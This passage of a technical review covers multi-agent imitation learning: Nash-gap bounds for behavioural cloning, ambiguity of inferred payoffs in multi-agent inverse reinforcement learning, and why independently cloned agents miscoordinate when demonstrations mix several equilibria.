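with probability at least $1-\eta$, where $A_{\max}$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. The proof first bounds a deviator's gain by the clone's errors in the states that the deviator visits. The data reveal the errors only in the experts' states, so the coefficient converts one average into the other. A version for $n$ players and arbitrary payoffs has the same form.

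In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best response to a clone that plays at random is to defect immediately. Against the real expert, that puts 90% of discounted play in the broken state. The experts never visit that state, so the ratio of the deviator's frequency there to theirs is infinite. If 1% of recorded games started in the broken state, the experts' frequency there would be 0.01, the deviator's would be about 0.90, and the ratio would be about 90.

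The constants in the bound are very large. With 10 states, 3 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both ratios at their minimum of 1, a 95% guarantee of a Nash gap below 1 takes about 2.8 billion trajectories. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding how the need for data grows than for estimating how much data a particular application would need.

When the coefficient is infinite, the bound gives no guarantee. Freihaut and colleagues show that a better proof could not remove this limitation. For any learner that has only the recorded data, there is a game in which the Nash gap stays on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ however much data the learner has, even if it knows the transition rule. The experts in this game follow a harmless path from the start. If a player deviates, play moves to a gate, a state in which each player has one safe action. If a player takes any other action there, the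 opponent can usually steer play into states where that player loses 1 at every later step.

The experts would act safely at the gate, so a deviator who faced them would neither gain nor lose by going there. The learner has no data from the gate, so it has to guess. The proof considers a family of games that differ in which action is safe. With three actions, any guessing rule misses the safe action two-thirds of the time, averaged over the family. Knowing the transition rule doesn't help, because each joint action at the gate leads to a different state and none of these states appears in the record.

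Because the game is zero-sum, it doesn't matter which equilibrium the players choose. Cloning still fails because the clones are not at an equilibrium. Unlike in the common-payoff example, one player's gain from deviating is the other's loss.

In simulations of a seven-state version of the game, cloning succeeded when the experts mixed two equilibria and so passed through the gate some of the time. It learned more slowly as they passed through less often, and failed when they never did.

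### Matching rates, and a gap that remains

How close is this to the best that any learner could do? Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, answer with a lower bound. They work with $C_{\max}$, the largest value that the coefficient takes over all the policies a learner might return, and with games of $H$ steps. To bring the Nash gap down to $\epsilon$, cloning needs at most on the order of

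$$\frac{H^4\,|\mathcal S|\,A_{\max}\,C_{\max}^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, any learner with only recorded data needs on the order of $C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$. Halving the permitted gap therefore quadruples the data in both formulas, and this is the sense in which cloning is "rate optimal".

The coefficient is squared in the guarantee for cloning but appears to the first power in the lower bound, so a coefficient of 90 multiplies the data requirement by 8,100 in one and by 90 in the other. The earlier paper's summary table gives the first power, but solving its theorem for $N$ gives the square. A rough count suggests that the first power is closer to correct. A clone's error in a given state shrinks with the square root of the number of times that state was recorded. If a state is 90 times rarer in the data, the learner needs about 90 times as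 many demonstrations to see it equally often, and there is no obvious reason for that factor to be squared.

The later paper also rules out an exception suggested by the first. Freihaut and colleagues had argued that with unlimited data the coefficient converges to its value for the experts' own policies, so cloning should work well if each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this can fail. Cooperation is the only best response to the real expert, and the ratio is 1, but the best response to the clone is to defect, which makes the ratio infinite. Even unlimited data does not bring the clone closer to the expert in a state that never occurs, so the best response to the clone need not become the best response to the expert.

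Freihaut and colleagues establish the same thing for zero-sum games with a three-state example. Player 2 alone decides whether play goes to a state where nobody wins anything or to a small game that slightly favours a competent player 1. An expert player 2 avoids the small game, so the demonstrations don't show how player 1 would have played it. If the clone of player 1 plays it badly, player 2 profits by choosing it. For any learner with only recorded data, the resulting Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$ in a game of $H$ steps. This bound is modest, about 1.65 in a game of 100 steps where the gap could be as large as 200 or so, but more data will not reduce it.

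The problem also arises in games not designed to produce it. In one test, two players raced to a corner of a three-by-three grid, where the first to arrive won 1 from the other. Although the game has only 72 possible positions, the clones' Nash gap stayed constant as the data grew, whether the experts played one equilibrium or mixed several. The gap was smaller with the mixture, which took the experts through more of the grid. Calculating $C_{\max}$ beforehand would help predict such failures, but this is reportedly hard even in a grid world. BLADES, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL avoid the problem by asking the experts what they would do in unfamiliar states. MALICE reweights the data, which removes the penalty for rare states but still requires the experts to visit every state.

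### What the imitation error can guarantee

In practice, a developer knows or can estimate the imitation error and wants to infer the Nash gap from it. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault and colleagues look for bounds on the gap that are *consistent*, meaning they fall to zero as the error does, and *tractable*, meaning a computer can evaluate them quickly.

If the experts visit every state, matching their state-action occupancy measure exactly is enough, because dividing the frequency of each state-action pair by the frequency of its state gives the experts' action probabilities. Matching only the state frequencies is not enough. If the experts never visit some states, even exact state-action matching can fail, as Tang and colleagues' example shows when adapted to discounted games.

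Even when the experts visit every state, a small cloning error can leave a large Nash gap. If 1% of games in the earlier prisoner's dilemma start in the broken state, the experts visit both states. Clones that match them perfectly in the intact state but always cooperate in the broken one have a cloning error of only 0.02, because the mistake affects 1% of the data and the action probabilities there differ by a total of 2. On average, the clones earn slightly more than the experts, 30 compared with 29.8. But a permanent defector earns 50 against them, so the Nash gap is 20. If one game in a thousand starts in the broken state, the same mistake gives an error of 0.002 and the gap is still 20. So no formula that uses the cloning error alone can be consistent here.

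A developer might settle for knowing how small the Nash gap could be for a given error. Bergerault and colleagues define this best case as the smallest Nash gap of any joint policy whose occupancy measure differs from that of some equilibrium by exactly $\epsilon_\rho$. Computing it is *PPAD-hard*, even for two players with a single payoff table that the developer knows completely.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a huge network of one-way links in which every point has at most one link in and one link out. If one point is known to begin a path, some other point must also begin or end a path, and the task is to find one. Following the path works but may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player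 payoff table is among the hardest problems in PPAD, and researchers believe no fast method exists.

Bergerault and colleagues prove the result by showing that a fast way to compute the best case could be used to find, action by action, which actions an equilibrium uses. Its probabilities would then follow from a set of linear equations and inequalities, so the best case is no easier to compute than an equilibrium.

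This result concerns only what the error alone implies about the best possible policy, and it does not rule out looser bounds that are quick to compute. A given policy can still be checked directly if the game is known, the other players' policies are fixed, and the states are few enough to list, because finding one player's best deviation is then an ordinary single-agent problem. Freihaut and colleagues measured the Nash gaps in their experiments this way.

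### When small errors stay small

The outlook is better when the experts' policies are dominant, because a deviator who faces the clones can then do no better than to play the expert's policy. Bergerault and colleagues obtain

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two players, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cloning error of 0.01, the error if each clone takes the wrong action once in 200 decisions, the bound is $4 \times 0.01/0.01 = 4$. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no Nash gap can exceed $2/(1-\gamma) = 20$, so the bound excludes most of the possible range but is not tight. The proof gives $2n-1$ in place of $2n$, which lowers the bound to 3. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 with the simpler $2n$ formula requires an error of 0.0025 or less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 400, which guarantees nothing because the gap cannot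 exceed 200.

Dominance matters here because it keeps the best response fixed while the other players' policies vary. Bergerault and colleagues generalise this with a condition that they call *best-response continuity*. Suppose the other players' policies differ from the experts' by at most $\epsilon$, averaged over the states the experts visit. The condition requires that every best response to them then differs from the player's own expert policy by at most $\delta(\epsilon)$, averaged in the same way. Here $\delta$ is a function with values between 0 (no change) and 2 (a completely different policy). The bound becomes

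$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}} + \delta(\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Dominant strategies correspond to $\delta = 0$. In the numerical example, the bound rises from 4 to 6 if the best response shifts by 0.02, and to its maximum of 20 if it shifts by 0.16. Unvisited states affect this bound only if a change in those states alters the best response, whereas they can by themselves make a bound based on the concentrability coefficient useless.

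The driving game shows that the condition can hold without dominance, but also that it can be crude. If both experts keep left, Left remains the best response after a small error, so $\delta$ is 0 for small errors. Suppose instead that both experts toss a coin and each clone chooses Left with probability 0.505, an error of 0.01. The best response jumps from a coin toss to always choosing Left, and $\delta$ is 1. With $\gamma = 0$, the bound is 1.04, which is more than the game's highest payoff, while the actual Nash gap is about 0.005. The bound is so loose because it depends on how much the policy changes, not on how much a player gains by changing it. Bergerault and colleagues suggest that rewarding players for randomness (entropy) would smooth out such jumps.

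In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the jump is as large as possible, and the loss actually occurs. The clones that always cooperate match the experts perfectly in the only state the experts visit, so $\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is 0. But the best response in that state changes from certain cooperation to certain defection, which makes $\delta(0) = 2$.

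## Payoff functions that explain the same equilibrium

A learner needs to know the experts' payoffs to predict what they would do in a changed game, even if it already knows how they would act in every state of the current one. A single equilibrium reveals little about those payoffs. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that infinitely many games fit the same equilibrium, even excluding games that differ only trivially.

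Freihaut and Ramponi later studied the whole collection of possible explanations. The *feasible payoff set* contains every payoff function under which the observed joint policy is a Nash equilibrium:

$$\mathcal R(\pi^E) = \left\{\, r \;:\; V_i^{\pi^E}(s) \ge V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}^E}(s) \text{ for every } i,\ s \text{ and } \pi_i' \right\},$$

where $V_i(s)$ is player $i$'s value when play starts from state $s$. The inequality has to hold in every state, so a wrong guess about an unvisited state can exclude the true payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, if the learner assumes that the experts would go on cooperating after a defection, the true payoffs no longer fit, because a player with those payoffs would gain 20 by defecting.

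A one-shot game with $n$ players and $m$ actions each has $n\,m^n$ payoffs. A pure equilibrium requires only that no player gains from any of their $m-1$ other actions, which gives $n(m-1)$ inequalities. With three players and ten actions, that is 27 inequalities on 3,000 numbers. In the Stag Hunt, the observation (Stag, Stag) puts 2 inequalities on 8 numbers:

$$r_1(\text{Stag},\text{Stag}) \ge r_1(\text{Hare},\text{Stag}), \qquad r_2(\text{Stag},\text{Stag}) \ge r_2(\text{Stag},\text{Hare}).$$

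Both hunters choosing Stag is a Nash equilibrium if neither would get more from Hare while the other chooses Stag. This condition doesn't depend on what a hunter gets when the other chooses Hare, so those payoffs can be anything.

### Lost and added equilibria

Freihaut and Ramponi give two payoff tables that fit (Stag, Stag) but describe very different games.

| | True payoffs | Stag dominant | Tied |
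|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Pure equilibria | both matches | (Stag, Stag) | (Stag, Stag) and both mismatches |

In the middle column, Stag is better whatever the partner does, so (Hare, Hare) is no longer an equilibrium. If the learner only has to reproduce the demonstrations, these payoffs work better than the true ones, because a solver must return (Stag, Stag), whereas with the true payoffs it might return (Hare, Hare). But they are misleading when circumstances change. Under these payoffs, a hunter would choose Stag even with a partner who always chooses Hare, when a real hunter would do better to choose Hare too.

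A learner can explain any pure equilibrium with payoffs that give each player 1 for the recorded action and 0 for any other. The recorded equilibrium is then the only one, but the payoffs contain no more information than a cloned policy. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest looking for an algorithm that guarantees a unique equilibrium under the inferred payoffs. The payoffs above already meet that condition, so uniqueness is not enough to predict behaviour in a new game.

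The last column has the opposite fault. A hunter whose partner chooses Stag gets 2 from either action, so (Hare, Stag) and (Stag, Hare) become equilibria. In the true game, both hunters get 0 from these outcomes, and one of them could gain 3 by switching.

For (Hare, Stag) to be an equilibrium, Hare must give hunter 1 at least as much as Stag, but the demonstrations require that it give no more, so the two payoffs must tie. A learner could therefore exclude both mismatches by requiring strict inequalities. This is not enough when there is a third action. Suppose each hunter can also choose Boar, and mismatches still give both hunters nothing in the real game. The inequalities from (Stag, Stag) do not involve (Hare, Boar), so a feasible payoff function can give both hunters 5 for it. (Hare, Boar) is then a strict equilibrium of the inferred game, although the real hunters would get nothing.

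If the demonstrations show the mixed equilibrium, even two actions are enough. In that equilibrium each hunter is indifferent between Stag and Hare, and reversing the sign of every payoff preserves the indifference. The table with −3 and −1 for the matches and 0 for the mismatches is therefore also feasible. Its pure equilibria are the two mismatches, so a learner that inferred this table would wrongly conclude that the hunters want to choose different actions.

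### How this differs from a single agent

Inferring one agent's payoffs is ambiguous too. A constant payoff function, for example, explains any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal, including policies that do very badly under the true payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi consider the single-agent ambiguity less harmful because all optimal policies have the same value, but that holds only under the inferred payoffs.

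If a lone agent's recorded policy is the *only* optimal policy under the inferred payoffs, solving for an optimal policy returns it. But in a game, the solver may return a different equilibrium, such as (Hare, Boar), even if each expert's policy is the only best response to the others' policies.

Fu and colleagues reduce the problem to single-agent inverse reinforcement learning. For each player, their method holds the other players to their recorded policies and infers that player's payoffs. It does not compute an equilibrium of the whole game or assume that the game has only one. They prove that the recorded joint policy is an equilibrium under the resulting payoffs, up to the error of the single-agent method.

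Because the method holds the other players fixed, it could infer from demonstrations of (Stag, Stag) that a hunter gets 3 for Stag and 0 for Hare regardless of what the partner does. Fu and colleagues found that payoffs learned this way can produce undesirable behaviour when the other players change. Auctions were an exception, because a bidder's payoffs have a known structure and depend on how much the bidder values the item. In simulated auctions, the method recovered accurate valuations under several common sets of rules.

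### Games over many steps

For a pure equilibrium of a Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi write the feasible payoffs explicitly. In a slightly corrected form, a payoff function is feasible exactly when, for each player $i$,

$$r_i(s,a) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_i(s') - A_i(s,a),$$

where $V_i$ can be any function of the state and turns out to be the player's value at the equilibrium. The term $A_i(s,a)$ is what the player loses through the joint action $a$ if everyone returns to the equilibrium afterwards. It is zero when all players take their recorded actions, and zero or more when only player $i$ departs from them. When any other player departs, it can be any number, positive or negative.

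The published formula sets $A_i$ to zero in the last case, which is too strict. In the Stag Hunt, it would require a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare to earn 3, the same as at (Stag, Stag), and so would exclude the true payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi's own examples leave these payoffs unconstrained.

The ambiguity from the terms in $V_i$ also arises in single-agent problems. For any function $h$ of the state, adding $h(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')$ to a player's payoffs leaves that player's incentives unchanged, because over a whole game the additions cancel except for $h$ at the starting state, which nobody's actions can change. The freedom in $A_i$ when other players deviate from the equilibrium exists only in games.

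Freihaut and Ramponi use this freedom to show that solving an inferred game can give a Nash gap on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$. In their example, two players each choose $a_1$ or $a_2$ at the first step. Both receive 1 at every later step if they match and 0 if they don't. Matching also gives one player 3 and the other 2 at the first step, and the action they match on determines which player gets 3.

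The experts play $(a_1,a_1)$. The proof gives a feasible payoff function under which the two profiles where the players choose different actions are also equilibria. If the solver returns one of these, both players truly receive zero at every step and either could do better by switching, so the true Nash gap is more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A solver that picks at random among the three pure equilibria of the inferred game has an expected Nash gap of at least 67.

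The proposition claims more than this proof supports. Freihaut and Ramponi state it for any algorithm that avoids constant payoffs, but they show only one bad choice from the feasible set. An algorithm that rewards players for their recorded actions also avoids constant payoffs, and it always leads back to the experts' equilibrium. The example also relies on ties, although a third action would make them unnecessary. The argument does show that fitting the demonstrations does not rule out a large Nash gap.

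They also ran the procedure 10,000 times on this game, which they label a Stag Hunt even though its players prefer different matches. Each run computed an equilibrium, chose payoffs that explained it, picked an equilibrium of the inferred game at random and measured its Nash gap under the true payoffs. The inferred games had equilibria that the original lacked, and the average Nash gap was above zero. How often such equilibria appear depends on how an algorithm chooses payoffs from the feasible set, so the experiment illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it for other algorithms.

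Well-chosen payoffs can be useful despite the ambiguity. In another experiment, Freihaut and Ramponi had two players cross a three-by-three grid to reach their goals. They chose payoffs under which the recorded policies beat individual deviations by as wide a margin as possible, and then changed the grid. Cloned policies still did reasonably well when upward moves from some squares succeeded only half the time, but when an obstacle blocked the way, one of them never reached its goal and the Nash gap was as large as it could be. Policies computed from the inferred payoffs performed better after the changes, especially when the learner had more data.

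### Requiring every equilibrium to fit

Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter definition, which admits a payoff function only if *all* the equilibria of the true game are also equilibria under it. In the Stag Hunt this removes most of the freedom. Let $d_S$ be how much better Stag is than Hare for hunter 1 when the partner chooses Stag, and $d_H$ how much better Hare is when the partner chooses Hare. The two pure equilibria require that neither is negative. At the mixed equilibrium, the partner chooses Stag with probability 1/4 and hunter 1 is indifferent, so

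$$\tfrac14\, d_S = \tfrac34\, d_H, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d_S = 3\,d_H.$$

The true values are 3 and 1. If the same holds for hunter 2, and the differences are not all zero, an inferred table has the same best responses as the true one, except for ties. If both hunters' differences are also positive, it has exactly the same equilibria.

Even then, the learner cannot tell which equilibrium is better. Adding 5 to both of hunter 1's payoffs when the other hunter plays Hare changes neither $d_S$ nor $d_H$, but it makes (Hare, Hare) worth 6 to hunter 1 and leaves (Stag, Stag) at 3. In a one-shot game, a bonus that depends only on what the other players do does not change a player's incentives. A learner could therefore identify every equilibrium correctly and still be badly wrong about the value gap.

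The stricter definition is also hard to apply. The learner would have to know every equilibrium of the game, but a group of experts normally shows only one. The learner can't compute the others without the payoffs it is trying to discover, and computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. A game can also have very many equilibria. The road network with ten junctions has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ if each junction can also have the mixed equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge the computational problem and instead consider experts at a logit equilibrium, whose randomness reveals more about their payoffs.

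### Estimating the whole set

Another response is to accept the ambiguity, estimate the whole feasible set, and choose a payoff function later. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data this takes when two players repeatedly play the same equilibrium of a one-shot game. The learner sees only the players' actions. It counts how often each player takes each action, treats these frequencies as the equilibrium, and returns every payoff table that fits them. Linear inequalities describe this set of tables, so a computer can search it easily.

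The error is the largest distance from any payoff table in either set, true or estimated, to the nearest table in the other set. The distance between two tables is their largest difference in any one payoff, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

For exact equilibria, no amount of data guarantees a small error in every case. Suppose hunter 2 always chooses Stag. If hunter 1 does too, hunter 1's payoff for Stag must be at least as high as for Hare. But if hunter 1 chooses Hare with probability one in a million, the two payoffs must be equal, because a player at equilibrium randomises only between equally good actions. A record of a few thousand rounds will almost certainly look the same in both cases. Yet a table with payoffs of 1 for Stag and −1 for Hare fits the first case and is at a distance of at least 1 from every table that fits the second.

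The problem becomes solvable if players take every action they use at all with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. For an error of $\epsilon$ and a failure probability of $\eta$, the number of observed rounds needed is then on the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{\log\!\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{m + \log(1/\eta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this in the worst case. The first term is the cost of seeing the rare actions. With $\pi_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.05$ it is about 300, since an action with probability 0.01 has a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 rounds. The second term is the cost of estimating the probabilities accurately.

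A learner can also use the larger set of all payoffs under which no player could gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. This set still contains the true payoffs, and rare actions no longer make it change abruptly. For small $\epsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $(m + \log(1/\eta))/(\epsilon^2\alpha)$ data, so making $\alpha$ ten times smaller requires ten times as much data.

Freihaut and Ramponi give a guarantee for pure equilibria of Markov games when the learner can sample the outcome of any joint action in any state. The number of samples required grows with the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 per state for five players with four actions each. In both settings, more data improves the accuracy of the estimated feasible set but does not shrink the set.

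### Searching a family of payoffs

The set does shrink if the learner knows something about the form of the payoffs. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, assume that the payoffs depend on a list of unknown parameters $\theta$, and look for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\pi'} \; \sum_{i=1}^n \left( V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}^E}(\theta) - V_i^{\pi^E}(\theta) \right).$$

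The inner maximum is the total the players could gain if each deviated alone from the recorded equilibrium. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\theta$ is feasible. The algorithm alternates between a small step that improves the players' deviations under the current parameters and a small step that changes the parameters to make those deviations less profitable.

The algorithm always evaluates deviations against the recorded policies, so it never has to compute an equilibrium, which makes the inverse problem easier than solving the game. In one-shot games where the gains are convex in $\theta$, and under some smoothness conditions, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps to bring the total gain below $\epsilon$. The feasible parameters also form a convex set, even when the equilibria of the game do not. For Markov games the number of steps is still polynomial,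 but it grows as $1/\epsilon^{10}$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of steps by 1,024.

How much a family of payoffs reduces the ambiguity depends on which equilibrium the learner observes. Suppose the learner knows the whole Stag Hunt table except the payoff $\theta$ for catching a stag together. If it observes (Stag, Stag), the total gain from deviating is zero for every $\theta \ge 0$, so it cannot even tell whether a shared stag is worth more than the 1 that two hare hunters get. If it observes the mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses Stag with probability $p$, it can solve for $\theta$. Indifference requires $\theta p = 1-p$, so a frequency of 1/4 gives $\theta = 3$. Goktas and colleagues note that, in general, a learner can identify the true parameters only if no two parameter values share an equilibrium.

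They also consider a learner who has only the experts' trajectories, not their policies. Their method searches for payoffs and a joint policy together, penalising both differences from the trajectories and profitable deviations. Because the policy has to reproduce the trajectories, information about which equilibrium the experts chose is not lost between inferring the payoffs and solving the game. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the search may stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution.

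On data from Spanish electricity markets, this approach predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. This is weak evidence that the inferred payoffs are the true ones, since different payoffs can explain the same behaviour.

### Comparing environments

Demonstrations from several environments can further narrow the set of possible payoff functions. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study players whose payoffs include private random shocks. With these shocks, the probability of an action shows how strongly a player prefers it, whereas an exact best response shows only which action is best.

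If a hunter's partner chooses Stag with probability $q$, the strength of the hunter's preference for Stag over Hare is $q\,d_S - (1-q)\,d_H$. Observing the hunter with one partner gives one equation in two unknowns, $d_S$ and $d_H$. Observing the hunter with a second partner who has a different $q$ gives another equation, and the two equations determine both unknowns.

In a game with several states, two kinds of ambiguity remain, and they need different remedies. The additions built from $h$ are invisible as long as the transition rule stays the same, however many rivals the player meets. Removing them when the payoffs are unrestricted requires data from a second transition rule. But changing the transition rule cannot separate payoffs that have the same average over the rivals' actions. That takes rivals with different policies, and with $|\mathcal S|$ states and $B$ possible joint actions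 of the rivals, the minimum number of policies is

$$\left\lceil \frac{|\mathcal S|\,B - 1}{|\mathcal S| - 1} \right\rceil.$$

Two states and one rival with two actions require three policies. Ten states and three such rivals require nine, or five if each rival's effect on the payoff adds to the others'. That many well-chosen environments, with two transition rules, determine the payoffs up to a constant, provided the player's own payoffs are the same in all of them. Groups that play different equilibria of the same game could supply some of the variation in policies if the learner knows which group produced each demonstration.

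These counts don't measure precision. Rivals who enter a market with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three policies, but the policies differ too little for a learner to estimate much from them. Liu and Lin show that if the policies vary a tenth as much, the learner needs at least on the order of 100 times as much data to estimate the separate effects of rivals equally well. For effects that depend on two rivals jointly, the factor is 10,000. Adding transition rules does not reduce the amount of data needed.

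In Liu and Lin's data on US airlines, American and Southwest both appeared on 241 routes, and Southwest was active on them 95.4% of the time. That leaves little variation from which to learn how Southwest's presence affects American's payoffs. Among the payoff differences that depended on the rival, even the most precisely estimated had an interval 52.7 units wide, compared with 8.9 units for the whole range of observed behaviour. Liu and Lin estimate that narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much data.

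## Demonstrations pooled from several equilibria

Many collections of demonstrations mix records from groups that played different equilibria, without labelling which group produced each record. A driving data set may combine records from countries that drive on the left and countries that drive on the right, or from one country before and after it changed sides. The collection as a whole does not come from an equilibrium, even though each record in it does.

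### Cloning each player separately

Suppose 80% of the records in the driving game show both drivers keeping left and 20% show both keeping right. Behavioural cloning fits each driver separately, so each clone learns to keep left 80% of the time. This matches each driver's frequency in the records, but the clones choose independently. Both keep left in $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of encounters and both keep right in 4%, so they match only 68% of the time. In the other 32%, one keeps left and the other keeps right, which never happens in the records.

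The experts always earn 1 and the clones earn 0.68 on average, which makes the value gap 0.32. A driver who switched to always keeping left would earn 0.8, so the Nash gap is 0.12. If the share of Left records is $q$, with $q \ge 1/2$, the formulas are

$$\mathrm{ValueGap} = 2q(1-q), \qquad \mathrm{NashGap} = (1-q)(2q-1).$$

| Share of Left records | Clones match | Value gap | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
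| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

The even pool puts the clones at the game's mixed equilibrium, so its Nash gap is zero although half their encounters fail.

Coordination becomes very unlikely as the number of players grows. Suppose there are $K$ equally common conventions, and each player takes a different action under each one. Then $n$ independent clones all follow the same convention with probability $K \times K^{-n} = K^{1-n}$. For two conventions and ten players, that is 1 in 512. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition*, prove the two-convention case and point out that the clones spread their play over $2^n$ joint actions, only two of which appear in the data.

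When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a policy trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the recorded actions (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*). If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the policy steers into it. This can happen with a single agent, and a policy that can represent several separate actions avoids it. But when several agents use such policies, their actions can still mismatch, because each agent may pick an action from a different equilibrium.

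### Modelling the convention

One remedy is to learn a single distribution over joint actions. In the driving game, this is a table that puts 0.8 on (Left, Left) and 0.2 on (Right, Right). But the table grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with four actions each have about a million joint actions per state.

A *latent variable* is more compact. It is an unrecorded quantity $z$ that stands for the convention, or for the assignment of roles, such as who gives way:

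$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z p(z) \prod_{i=1}^n \pi_i(a_i \mid s, z).$$

The players choose independently once $z$ is fixed. In the driving game, both drivers go left under one value of $z$, which has probability 0.8, and right under the other, which has probability 0.2. The learner does not observe $z$, but it can fit $p(z)$ and the policies together by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded joint actions. When the players follow a common $z$, the result is a correlated equilibrium.

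In a game with many steps, the players may have to draw $z$ once and keep it. For example, two robot arms carrying a pot can go around an obstacle on either side. If they drew a new $z$ at every step, they would agree on each movement but might keep changing direction.

Training can also fail to put the convention into $z$. Datres and colleagues study single-agent policies in which an encoder reads the recorded action and produces $z$. Such a policy can exactly reproduce $K$ equally common ways of acting only if $z$ carries at least $\log K$ units of information about the action beyond what the state reveals. This is one bit for two equally common conventions and, by the same reasoning, about 0.72 bits for the 80/20 pool. But training usually penalises $z$ for depending on the action, because the action is not available when the policy is used. Datres and colleagues prove that under the usual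 penalty the information in $z$ is at most a constant divided by the penalty's weight, so a heavy penalty removes the convention from $z$.

*Diffusion models* need no explicit $z$. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until an action, or a whole planned path, remains. Different noise can lead to different conventions. Datres and colleagues show, however, that a smooth map from noise to actions cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated actions. Unless the map has sharp transitions, some noise will lead to actions between the conventions. They also found that standard robot simulation benchmarks contain few states with several distinct recorded actions, and that policies that predict one action remained competitive on them. Good scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle several conventions.

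### Agents without a shared cue

Could agents that act separately reproduce the 80/20 pool if the training were good enough? They cannot if they move at the same time, see only the state, and use independent sources of randomness. Player $i$'s action is then a function $a_i = f_i(s, u_i)$ of the state and a private random number $u_i$. Because the random numbers are independent, so are the actions, and

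$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^n \Pr(a_i \mid s).$$

Training the agents together may produce better functions $f_i$, but it cannot make the actions depend on each other. If two drivers choose Left with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, they choose different sides with probability $q_1(1-q_2) + q_2(1-q_1)$. This is zero only if both probabilities are 1 or both are 0. The drivers must therefore give up one of the conventions or sometimes choose different sides.

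A shared cue, such as a common random seed, a road sign or a message, removes this limit. Agents can also use each other's actions as the cue if they can recover from a first mismatch. Suppose two arms each choose a side at random with equal probability and choose again whenever they see that they disagree. Half of the pairs disagree after one draw, and about 3% still disagree after five. In the 80/20 pool this procedure also ends in agreement, but it settles on Left 94% of the time ($0.64/0.68$), so it does not preserve the proportions in the data. It also requires time to draw again, which two cars approaching each other at speed may not have.

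In *MIMIC-D*, Dong, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) built robot policies that rely on this kind of adjustment. Each robot has its own diffusion policy, which uses the robot's observations, including the positions of the other robots, to plan a path. The robot follows the first part of the path, observes again and replans. The robots exchange no messages.

In the main simulation, two agents had to swap places around a central obstacle. The training data contained six solutions in equal shares. In two, the agents passed on opposite sides of the obstacle, and in the other four they used the same side and one gave way. The table shows how many runs out of 100 had a collision.

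| Method | With the other agent | With the obstacle | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 18 | 98 | 98 |
| Multi-agent adversarial imitation | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Diffusion without sight of the other agent | 52 | 1 | 52 |
| MIMIC-D | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Behavior cloning averaged the paths, and its agents drove through the obstacle almost every time. Diffusion alone nearly eliminated those collisions, but the agents still hit each other in half the runs. Once the agents could see each other, collisions between them fell to 12.

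The improvement must come from the agents' observations of each other. Dong and colleagues also credit joint training, in which the policies share a loss, but that loss is the sum of the policies' separate losses and each policy has its own parameters, so each policy's gradient depends only on its own errors. The diffusion baseline used the same shared loss and still had 52 collisions.

Another measure was the distance between the generated paths and the demonstrations, where lower is better. MIMIC-D scored 1.50 and 1.24 for the two agents, and diffusion in which neither agent could see the other scored 1.20 and 1.74. The two methods look about equally faithful because the measure compares each agent's paths separately and does not account for mismatched pairs.

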